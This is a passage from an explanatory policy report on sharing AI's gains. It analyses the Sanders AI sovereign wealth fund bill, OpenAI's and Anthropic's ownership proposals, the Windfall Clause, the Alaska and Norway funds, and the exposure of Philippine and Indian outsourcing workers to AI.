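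With half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. Its directors could put workers' welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that Sanders told reporters the commission could work to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. The fund's two purposes would then conflict, because holding back a profitable product to protect jobs would reduce the money available for dividends.

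### Where the $1,000 comes from

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that a 5% annual payout would give everyone more than $1,000. With about 342 million Americans, the arithmetic is right:

$7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion

$350 billion / 342 million = $1,023 each

The $7 trillion estimate is harder to check. It implies that the covered businesses are worth $14 trillion. In June, three of the best-known developers were together worth about $3.6 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026). A half share of them would be worth $1.8 trillion, and that includes SpaceX's rockets and satellites. Most of the rest would have to come from chipmakers and from the AI businesses of companies such as Google and Microsoft, which have no separate share price.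 The estimate also assumes that investors would value these companies as highly after the law passed as before.

Turning the shares into cash is a bigger problem. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends, although he concedes that many AI firms make no profit. To pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to distribute $700 billion, or 5% of their value, to all their shareholders. Large technology companies usually pay out less than 1%. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $205 per person.

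Congress would also have to approve the payments every year and could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead. Even the full $1,023 would replace only about 2% of the claims handler's take-home pay. Paying every adult as much as she used to take home would require a fund of about $234 trillion, more than seven years of American output.

### Expropriation and investment

Tad DeHaven, of the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* contrasts this with Sanders's argument that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, including books, songs and computer code. Sanders's argument is a good reason for developers to pay for what they used, but it doesn't explain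 why they should owe half the company, and it barely applies to a firm that makes chips or warehouse robots.

The American Action Forum points out that the bill would also override company rules on issuing shares, which normally require directors or shareholders to approve. Companies would almost certainly argue in court that this takes their property without compensation. Some of that property belongs to ordinary savers. Someone with $100,000 in a pension account, a fifth of it in the taxed companies, would lose $10,000 at once and need about ten years of $1,000 payments to get it back. People who own no shares would gain from the first payment.

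If investors believed the government would take shares only once, the tax would do little to discourage later investment. But the bill would also make companies give the fund a new share for every share they later issue, including those they give employees as pay. A company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, might sell $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre worth $12 billion. The company would then be worth $112 billion. The fund would own $56 billion of that and the new investors $10 billion, leaving the original private owners with $46 billion, $4 billion less than before. They would break even only if the data centre were worth $20 billion.

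If the company borrowed the $10 billion instead, the fund would bear half the cost and the owners would gain $1 billion. The rule would therefore encourage AI companies to borrow, and the Bank of England is already worried about their debt.

The threshold creates a similar problem for start-ups. In the earlier example, where only one of ten AI start-ups succeeds, the bill would take half of the winner once its sales passed $200 million but cover none of the losses on the other nine. The investors' 10% gain would become a 45% loss. A tax on future share issues at a much lower rate, or one that applied only to today's largest companies, would do less damage.

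BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee on the day Sanders introduced it and had not moved by August. Roll Call considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce it.

### What OpenAI has offered

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026, two months before the Sanders bill. The government and AI companies would agree on how to finance it. The fund could invest in both AI companies and firms that use AI, and pay the returns to citizens. It could therefore own part of the insurer as well as the insurer's AI supplier. But OpenAI did not commit to a contribution, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

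Sam Altman first raised the idea with President Trump in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump spoke of a partnership with the American public and said "it would be a beautiful thing". His officials disagreed on how to do it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares in children's investment accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (Mueller, *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*, 2026).

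NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) describes a proposal, which emerged in July, for each leading AI company to give 5% of its shares to a government fund modelled on Alaska's. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* called OpenAI's talks with the administration "very preliminary", and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. No agreement had become public by early December 2026.

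OpenAI's latest reported valuation is $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), which makes a 5% stake worth $62.5 billion. The table compares this with larger stakes, using the $14 trillion implied by Sanders's estimate and assuming that a fund could pay out 5% of its value each year.

| Public stake | Value per American | Payment per year |
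| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of OpenAI | $183 | $9 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $2,050 | $102 |
| 50% of all those companies | $20,500 | $1,023 |

The smallest stake, 5%, would be weak insurance even if OpenAI's value rose fortyfold to $50 trillion. It would then pay each American about $365 a year.

### A regulator that owns shares

When OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake to the government became public, the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. It had already asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour. Ethan Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits.

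A stake in the AI companies would give the government a financial reason to be lenient with them. If delaying an unsafe model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, or $125 billion, a government that owned 5% would lose $6.25 billion on paper, and one that owned half would lose $62.5 billion. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that owning shares would also give the government an incentive to help AI companies grow. DeHaven adds that the government also buys from these companies, investigates them and can prosecute them.

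Sanders wants the votes to restrain the companies, so he would see closer government involvement as an advantage. His bill forbids the fund to bail out AI companies and bars commissioners from holding shares in them, but these rules do not keep Congress from coming to rely on the dividends. Shares without votes would reduce political interference in the companies, but the government would still profit from regulating them lightly. A separate regulator whose budget did not depend on the fund would help more.

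The American government already owns about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, a stake it acquired in August 2025 for $8.9 billion. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, during a broad rally in chip stocks. The public made money on paper, but one lucky investment is no evidence that officials can pick the right companies.

### Accounts in people's own names

Bessent's idea would build on Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025. Parents can open one for any child, and the Treasury deposits $1,000 for American citizens born from 2025 through 2028. Families, employers and charities can add money. The accounts invest in low-cost funds that follow a broad index of mostly American companies, so children already own small pieces of the listed technology firms. Adding shares in an unlisted company would probably require changing the law.

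A child born in 2026 generally cannot withdraw the money until 2044, after which the account works much like an ordinary retirement account. If the Treasury's $1,000 earned 5% a year after inflation, it would grow to about $2,400 in today's money by 2044. That would help modestly with college, but it would not help a 24-year-old whom no insurer will hire today.

Axios reports that Anthropic proposes capital accounts for everyone, with "priority given" to people whose jobs are exposed to AI. How much each person received would depend heavily on that priority. If the companies in Sanders's estimate gave 5% of their shares, worth $700 billion, an equal split would give each American about $2,050. Divided among only the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, it would be about $19,000 each. If it went only to the 6.1 million of those workers who are also poorly placed to cope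 with a layoff, each would receive about $115,000, which at a 4% return would pay $4,600 a year.

Allocating shares only by how exposed a person's job is to AI would favour many lawyers and software developers who are likely to find other work. A list based on current jobs would also leave out graduates who never got a job. Accounts could hold shares in many industries, which would protect people better than AI shares alone if the AI boom ended in a crash.

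### Promising the money in advance

Companies could promise part of their future profits instead of shares. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies commit in advance to give away a large part of any profits that became extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. A company might agree because the promise costs little while such profits are unlikely, and it could bring goodwill and help with recruitment.

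The proposal's illustrative brackets work like income tax brackets. With world output at about $120 trillion, a company that earned $2.4 trillion in a year, or 2% of that output, would owe the following.

| Part of the year's profit | Share given away | Amount owed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $120 billion (0.1% of world output) | 0% | $0 |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion (0.1–1%) | 1% | $10.8 billion |
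| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion (1–10%) | 20% | $240 billion |
| Above $12 trillion | 50% | $0 |

The total is about $251 billion, or roughly a tenth of the profit. Shared equally among everyone in the world, it would come to about $30 each. A company that earned $200 billion, a huge profit by today's standards, would owe only $0.8 billion. The clause would therefore do almost nothing for people who lose their jobs before profits reach the third bracket.

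The main weakness of such a promise is that it would be hard to enforce. American courts usually let directors make reasonable corporate gifts, and a company could turn the promise into a binding contract with a charity that had the right to sue. But the company could keep its reported profits low by reinvesting everything or cutting prices, or it could move its best models to an affiliate that never signed. It could also offer the charity a smaller sum and threaten years of litigation if the charity refused. By the time a company earned 2% of world output, it might have more influence over governments than the charity did. Shares held by an independent trustee from the start would be harder to take back.

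### How OpenAI's own promise changed

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. When it began taking outside investment in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. In October 2025, before any investor came near the cap, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. The attorneys general of California and Delaware examined the change and did not block it.

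The exchange left the foundation much better off if OpenAI's value is ordinary and much worse off if it is extreme, so the public lost much of its protection in the case where it would need it most. The investors' capped claims might, for illustration, have added up to $2 trillion. If OpenAI were worth $1.25 trillion, the foundation would have received nothing under the old rule, but its 26% stake would now be worth $325 billion. If OpenAI were worth $50 trillion, the foundation would have received $48 trillion under the old rule, but its stake would now be worth $13 trillion.

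The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The warrant could restore some of the loss, but PitchBook (2026) reports that the number of shares is undisclosed, so outsiders cannot calculate how much. Later share sales have also reduced the foundation's original percentage, as they do for any shareholder who doesn't buy more.

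The foundation appoints the company's directors and initially pledged $25 billion for health research and making society more resilient to AI. Its very large charitable holding shows that a company can set aside shares on this scale and still attract investors. But the foundation's board decides who benefits, and displaced workers have no claim on the money and no vote.

### How Alaska's dividend shrank

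Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to save at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals. The Alaska Permanent Fund invests the money, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend. For decades the state based the dividend on five years of investment earnings, so one bad year on the stock market did not wipe it out.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of similar states and found that the dividend did not reduce the share of people with jobs. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that spending by recipients created enough work to offset any drop in the number of people wanting jobs. The result is weaker evidence about a dividend large enough to live on, or about an economy in which businesses meet extra demand with AI.

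Alaska stopped following the formula during a budget crisis caused by falling oil prices. Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend roughly in half, and a year later the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend needed the legislature's approval each year. Since then, legislators have set the amount in budget negotiations. It was $3,284 in 2022, including extra energy relief, and $1,000 in 2025.

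Alaska's fund did not run short of money. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the Alaska fund's assets at over $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each of the state's 740,000 or so residents. A 5% payout would be around $6,000 a person, six times the 2025 dividend. But the state, which has no income tax, now spends most of what it draws from the fund on public services. Sanders's bill has the same weakness, because it sets a 5% payout but lets each Congress decide how much of it people receive as cash.

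The dividend's popularity did not protect it from cuts either. In 1999, 83% of Alaskan voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. In a 2017 survey for the Economic Security Project, 64% preferred a state income tax to ending the dividend. Politicians nevertheless found it easier to cut the dividend than to introduce the tax. Support for a new AI dividend might be weaker than Alaska's experience suggests, since only 17% of Americans in the Blue Rose poll favoured direct income support for people who lost their jobs to AI. However, that question did not mention owning shares, and people may see owning shares differently from receiving a benefit.

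### How Norway limits its risk

Norway's fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen but pays no personal dividends. The government can spend only the fund's expected return, which it estimates at about 3% a year after inflation, or roughly $9,000 per citizen. That money helps pay for public services. This limit is a political agreement that parliament can relax in a crisis, but it has kept governments from spending the fund's principal for more than two decades.

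The money comes mostly from a 78% tax on oil profits and from the state's own holdings, including two-thirds of the oil company Equinor. Companies kept investing despite the high tax, partly because the state bears a large part of their costs and losses. An AI fund could similarly share costs by paying for some of its shares or contributing when companies raised new capital.

Norway also diversified its oil wealth by investing it around the world. Its fund invests only abroad, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in an ordinary company. A public fund that started with AI shares could sell some each year and buy shares in other industries. This would protect it if the AI boom collapsed or a foreign rival overtook today's leaders, and it would reduce the conflict between owning companies and regulating them. But the fund would give up some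 of its gains if today's AI companies came to dominate the economy, and it would lose votes that Sanders wants to use to control them.

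## What would protect people in countries without AI companies?

Nothing in force today would replace the wages of people in poorer countries who lose export jobs to AI. When an American insurer replaces a call centre in Manila with software, the Philippines loses the wages and the tax on them, while the profit is made in the United States. In late 2026, outsourcing companies in the Philippines and India were still adding staff, though growth in the Philippines had slowed sharply. Most people in poorer countries do other kinds of work, and cheap medical advice or tutoring from AI could help many of them.

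### One job in Manila

Suppose the insurer in the earlier example also pays a company in Manila to answer customers' calls. Philippine contact centres earn an average of $20,100 a year per worker, according to *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026) by IBPAP, the country's outsourcing association. The other figures in the table are invented but plausible.

| Per year | With a worker in Manila | With an American AI service |
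| --- | --- | --- |
| The insurer pays | $20,100 | $5,000 |
| The worker earns | $6,000 | Nothing |
| Philippine tax and social insurance on her pay and spending | $1,800 | Nothing |
| Extra American tax on company profits | None | Up to $3,600 |

The last line applies the 21% corporate tax to the insurer's $15,100 saving and to a $2,000 profit at the AI company. If competition made the insurer cut its premiums instead, American customers would get most of the benefit.

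The Philippines loses more than the worker's pay, because the $20,100 also paid for her supervisor, the office and the electricity. The money came in dollars, which the country needs to buy imported fuel and food. If she finds a job in a local shop at half the pay, she recovers $3,000 a year, but the shop earns no dollars. With fewer dollars coming in, the peso would probably fall. A weaker peso would make other Philippine exports cheaper for foreigners and imports more expensive for Filipinos.

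Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a base there, such as an office. The AI company has no office in the Philippines, and in this case its customer is American too.

### Outsourcing in 2025 and 2026

The table combines IBPAP's figures with those from Nasscom, the Indian industry's association, in *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026). The Indian headcount comes from Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*.

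| | Philippines, 2025 | India, year to March 2026 (estimates) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers | 1.89 million | 5.95 million |
| Revenue | $40.3 billion | $315 billion, including $246 billion from exports |
| Growth in revenue | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Growth in staff | About 4% | 2.3% |

The Philippine IT-BPM workforce grew by about 8% in 2023, and the industry association IBPAP forecasts growth of less than 3% for 2026. In July, IBPAP cut its targets for 2028, citing AI and foreign competition, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026). It now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million workers, so the industry could end up smaller than it is today. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* reports that the original target was 2.5 million.

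The economist JC Punongbayan warns against blaming AI for the whole downgrade. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), he calculates that the old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year, so part of the cut corrects earlier optimism. He adds that clients may be holding back because of American proposals to discourage offshoring, such as the Keep Call Centers in America bill. Industry totals cannot separate these causes or show how many people the companies would have hired without AI.

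India's figures are harder to interpret. The five largest IT companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 a year earlier, when Tata Consultancy Services was laying off nearly 20,000 people. But an analyst quoted in Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) expects the full year's hiring to be the lowest in a decade. The Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) cites data from the staffing firm Xpheno showing that headcount at major technology companies fell 3% in 2026. The two counts may cover different groups of staff.

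It is also unclear who in India is losing out. CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026) reports that the biggest firms are hiring far fewer graduates, as in the United States. But graduates still make up most of the net increase in staff. A recruiter told Business Standard that layoffs exceed replacement hiring mainly among people with five to twelve years' experience, in work such as manual testing and software maintenance.

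AI can reduce export earnings before it eliminates any jobs. The chief executive of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian firm, says in Tuoi Tre News' *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (2026) that clients want the same work for 25% to 30% less. At those prices, a company needs 33% to 43% more work to keep its revenue steady. Persistent's revenue still grew 16% in a year, partly because it won contracts that once went to larger firms. Four of the largest firms grew by only 1% to 3%. Some clients also now use AI to do work they used to outsource.

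### Why low wages do not protect exports

A clinic in a provincial Philippine town that pays a clerk $3,000 a year has no reason to replace her with an AI service that costs $5,000. The American insurer does have a reason to buy the service, because it pays $20,100 for a call-centre worker. Low wages therefore protect the clerk until the price of the service falls below her pay, but they don't protect the call-centre worker.

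Poorer countries also have fewer jobs that today's AI could do. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combines employment figures for 141 countries with estimates of how much of each occupation's work AI could speed up. Office and professional work accounts for 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. Luxembourg, the most exposed country, scores 2.6 times as high as Burundi, the least exposed. Workplaces in poorer countries still use little AI because of high costs and a lack of digital skills, according to *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026).

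All of this slows displacement at home. But foreign customers decide whether to automate export jobs, and they usually have fast internet, skilled staff and money to invest.

### Money sent home

The loss can also reach a country through its emigrants. Tajikistan received $6.8 billion in remittances from workers abroad in 2024, equal to 47.9% of its national output, and nearly four-fifths of its remittances come from Russia. Tajikistan's own mix of jobs makes it less exposed to AI than about four in five countries. When Murugan and colleagues count the exposure of the countries where its emigrants work, it becomes more exposed than about three in four. The same calculation raises exposure in 17 of the other 18 countries where remittances exceed a tenth of output. Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador receive remittances equal to about a quarter of their output, more than 80% of them from the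 United States.

The method probably overstates the danger from software, because it assumes emigrants are as exposed as the average person in the host country. Many emigrants work in construction, cleaning or care, which AI cannot yet do. A Tajik builder in Moscow would lose work only indirectly, for instance if displaced accountants stopped buying flats or started looking for building jobs. If AGI could also operate robots, his job would be at risk too, and the method's estimate would be closer to the truth.

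### Would rich and poor countries grow apart?

Most economic models predict that AI will widen the gap between countries. In the International Monetary Fund's model, described in *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), AI could boost growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better preparation would narrow the difference but probably not close it. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) predicts a temporary divergence that could still last a long time. Richer countries adopt AI earlier, and poorer ones meanwhile face a higher cost of capital.

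The income gap between countries can widen without anyone becoming poorer. If AI raised incomes by 10% in a rich country and 4% in a poor one, both would be better off, and a tenfold gap between them would grow to 10.6-fold.

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, describes a worse possibility, in which AI makes poor countries poorer. Many of these countries earn their living from cheap labour, and labour-saving machines lower its price. Suppose the Philippines sells an hour of call handling for $10, enough to buy a can of fuel. If AI drives the price of that hour down to $5, the country has to sell two hours to buy the same can. The Philippines becomes poorer even though the world as a whole becomes richer. Korinek and Stiglitz fear that this could undo much of what poor countries gained by exporting,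 which for decades was their most reliable way to catch up.

*The Next Great Divergence* (2026), by the United Nations Development Programme, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which created most of today's income gap between countries. It reports that two in three people use AI tools in some rich countries, but only about 5% do in many poor ones. Within developing economies, nearly all the value of AI use goes to a small group of professionals, according to *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026), an IMF paper based on usage data.

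These models mostly concern AI that helps people work faster. AGI would strengthen Korinek and Stiglitz's argument in particular, because it would lower the value of labor, which poor countries have in abundance.

### The case that poor countries gain most

In a village with no doctor, a chatbot that answers a question about a rash replaces nobody, and it can improve care much more than it would in Boston, where the patient could have seen a doctor instead. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* accordingly calls AI a rare path to greater prosperity at a time of weak development. It argues that countries can benefit from low-cost tools without building huge models of their own, if they adapt the tools to local languages and institutions.

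Early trials support some of this. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, staff who used an assistant based on an OpenAI model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The study, in which OpenAI took part, covered nearly 40,000 visits and found no clear difference in how patients fared. In Nigeria, a six-week after-school programme with a chatbot and a teacher raised test scores enough to move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile. The comparison group had no after-school lessons, so the extra hours of teaching may explain part of the gain. In 2025 India's government used AI weather models to tell 38 million farmers when the monsoon was likely to arrive.

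For most people in these countries, such services could well matter more than outsourcing jobs, which employ about 4% of Filipino workers and 1% of Indian ones. But better harvests and fewer medical errors would not replace a former call-centre worker's wages or most of the dollars her job brought into the country. A poor country could therefore gain a great deal from AI overall and still need to compensate workers like her.

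### Who has any protection now

Only 52% of the world's people have any social protection, according to International Labour Organization (ILO) figures that Anthropic cites. The ILO counts anyone with at least one benefit, such as a pension or child allowance, so far fewer people have insurance against losing a job. In the same report, the ILO estimates that about one in six unemployed people receives unemployment benefits. The Philippines pays insured workers half their average pay for up to two months. The worker in Manila, who earned $500 a month, would get at most $500 in total.

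To pay people quickly, a government needs a way to identify them, check whether they qualify and send them money. Togo managed this in April 2020, when Covid restrictions stopped many people from working. Its Novissi programme let informal workers apply by dialling a short code on any mobile phone. A computer checked their voter-card number, which was linked to their occupation and home district, and sent the money to a phone account, often within minutes. More than half a million people received about $20 a month, with slightly more for women.

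Togo could start payments quickly because it had just updated its voter register for an election and many people already used mobile money. The voter records did not identify the rural poor well, so researchers later used satellite images and phone records to find the poorest people. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) found that this method missed fewer of them than choosing recipients by district, but more than a full register of households would have. People without a phone or a voter card could not apply. The payments also ended within months, since a fast payment system still needs a source of money.

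### Taxing AI across borders

Because the profits arise abroad, poorer countries would need some of the money to cross a border.

| Remedy | Law or money behind it in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Sales tax on foreign AI services | Law in many countries, including the Philippines since 2025 |
| Minimum tax of 15% on large companies' profits | Law in dozens of countries, but American groups are exempt from the main rules |
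| A share of profits for the countries where customers live | A 2021 agreement and a draft treaty that is not in force |
| Company promises to share gains worldwide | No binding promise to displaced workers abroad |
| Aid | Public money, but less of it |
| Cheap access to AI | Free and open models |
| Migration | National visa rules and some agreements between countries |

The sales tax is the most practical of these. The Philippines charges 12% on digital services from abroad, which brings in $2.40 a month from a $20 AI subscription. Replacing one call-centre worker's pay would take the tax on 208 subscriptions. If a tenth of the industry's workers lost their jobs, replacing their pay would take the tax on about 39 million subscriptions, in a country of some 115 million people.

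A tax collected where people use AI also gives a country no revenue from the AI that replaces its exports. The insurer uses its AI service in the United States, so a sales tax or token tax on that service would go to the American government.

The 2021 agreement, negotiated by about 140 countries, would let countries where the largest companies have customers tax a share of those companies' profits. Together, these countries could tax a quarter of the profits above 10% of revenue. Suppose an AI company makes a $30 billion profit on revenue of $100 billion and has 1% of its customers in the Philippines. The Philippines could then tax $50 million of that profit. At a 25% rate, this would raise $12.5 million, enough to replace the pay of about 2,100 call-centre workers. The treaty cannot take effect without the United States, and President Trump rejected the whole agreement on his first day back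 in office in January 2025.

In January 2026 the negotiating countries kept the minimum tax but weakened it by exempting American-owned groups from its main rules. Countries can still top up the tax on profits that those groups report locally, but the AI company in the example reports none in Manila.

American pressure has also worked against national taxes. Canada dropped its 3% tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks, and India had abolished its 6% levy on online advertising two months earlier. Members of the United Nations are negotiating a tax convention that would include rules on services sold across borders, and they aim to finish in 2027. The United States withdrew from the negotiations in February 2025.

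### Promises, aid and access to AI

No leading AI company has adopted the Windfall Clause, which could have sent money to people anywhere. Anthropic describes the principles of its framework as global, but its detailed proposals cover only the United States. Sanders's fund would also pay only Americans. The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity, and its initial pledge of $25 billion comes to about $3 per person worldwide.

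Aid can reach countries that have nothing to tax, but donors have been cutting it. *Debt relief and remittances can offset foreign aid cuts for most countries* (2026) finds that most countries could make up the loss through lower debt payments or higher remittances, though some could do neither. Its upper estimate for remittances assumes that every working-age emigrant sends money home each month. If AI reduced emigrants' earnings, remittances would shrink just when countries needed them to replace aid.

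Free AI is already available almost everywhere. Companies can withdraw free services or start charging for them, but a country that has downloaded an open model can keep using it. The country still needs computers and electricity to run the model, and often better data in its own languages. UNDP suggests that neighbouring countries share these costs, for example through a common cloud for AI research in South-East Asia. This access supports the gains in health and schooling but does not replace lost pay.

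### Migration and savings abroad

Moving to a richer country raises a worker's pay more directly than any of these schemes, and the benefits can spread at home. *Abundance from Abroad* (Khanna et al., 2026) studied Philippine provinces whose emigrants' earning prospects improved by different amounts. A large improvement (one standard deviation) raised income earned within the province by 6.5% in the long run, not counting money sent home. If emigrants' prospects got worse, income in their home provinces could presumably fall.

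Ageing countries still need carers and builders, so more visas for such work could help for as long as robots cannot do it. Current policy in the United States would reduce the benefit, because since January 2026 the country has charged a 1% tax on remittances that people pay for in cash.

A country can also insure itself without a treaty by investing some of its pension savings or reserves in shares of foreign companies. But replacing the pay of all 1.89 million outsourcing workers in the Philippines would cost about $11 billion a year. At a 4% return, that would require a fund of $284 billion, more than half of the country's annual output. The Philippines could build a smaller fund over time. Countries such as Burundi have little to invest, so they would depend much more on aid.
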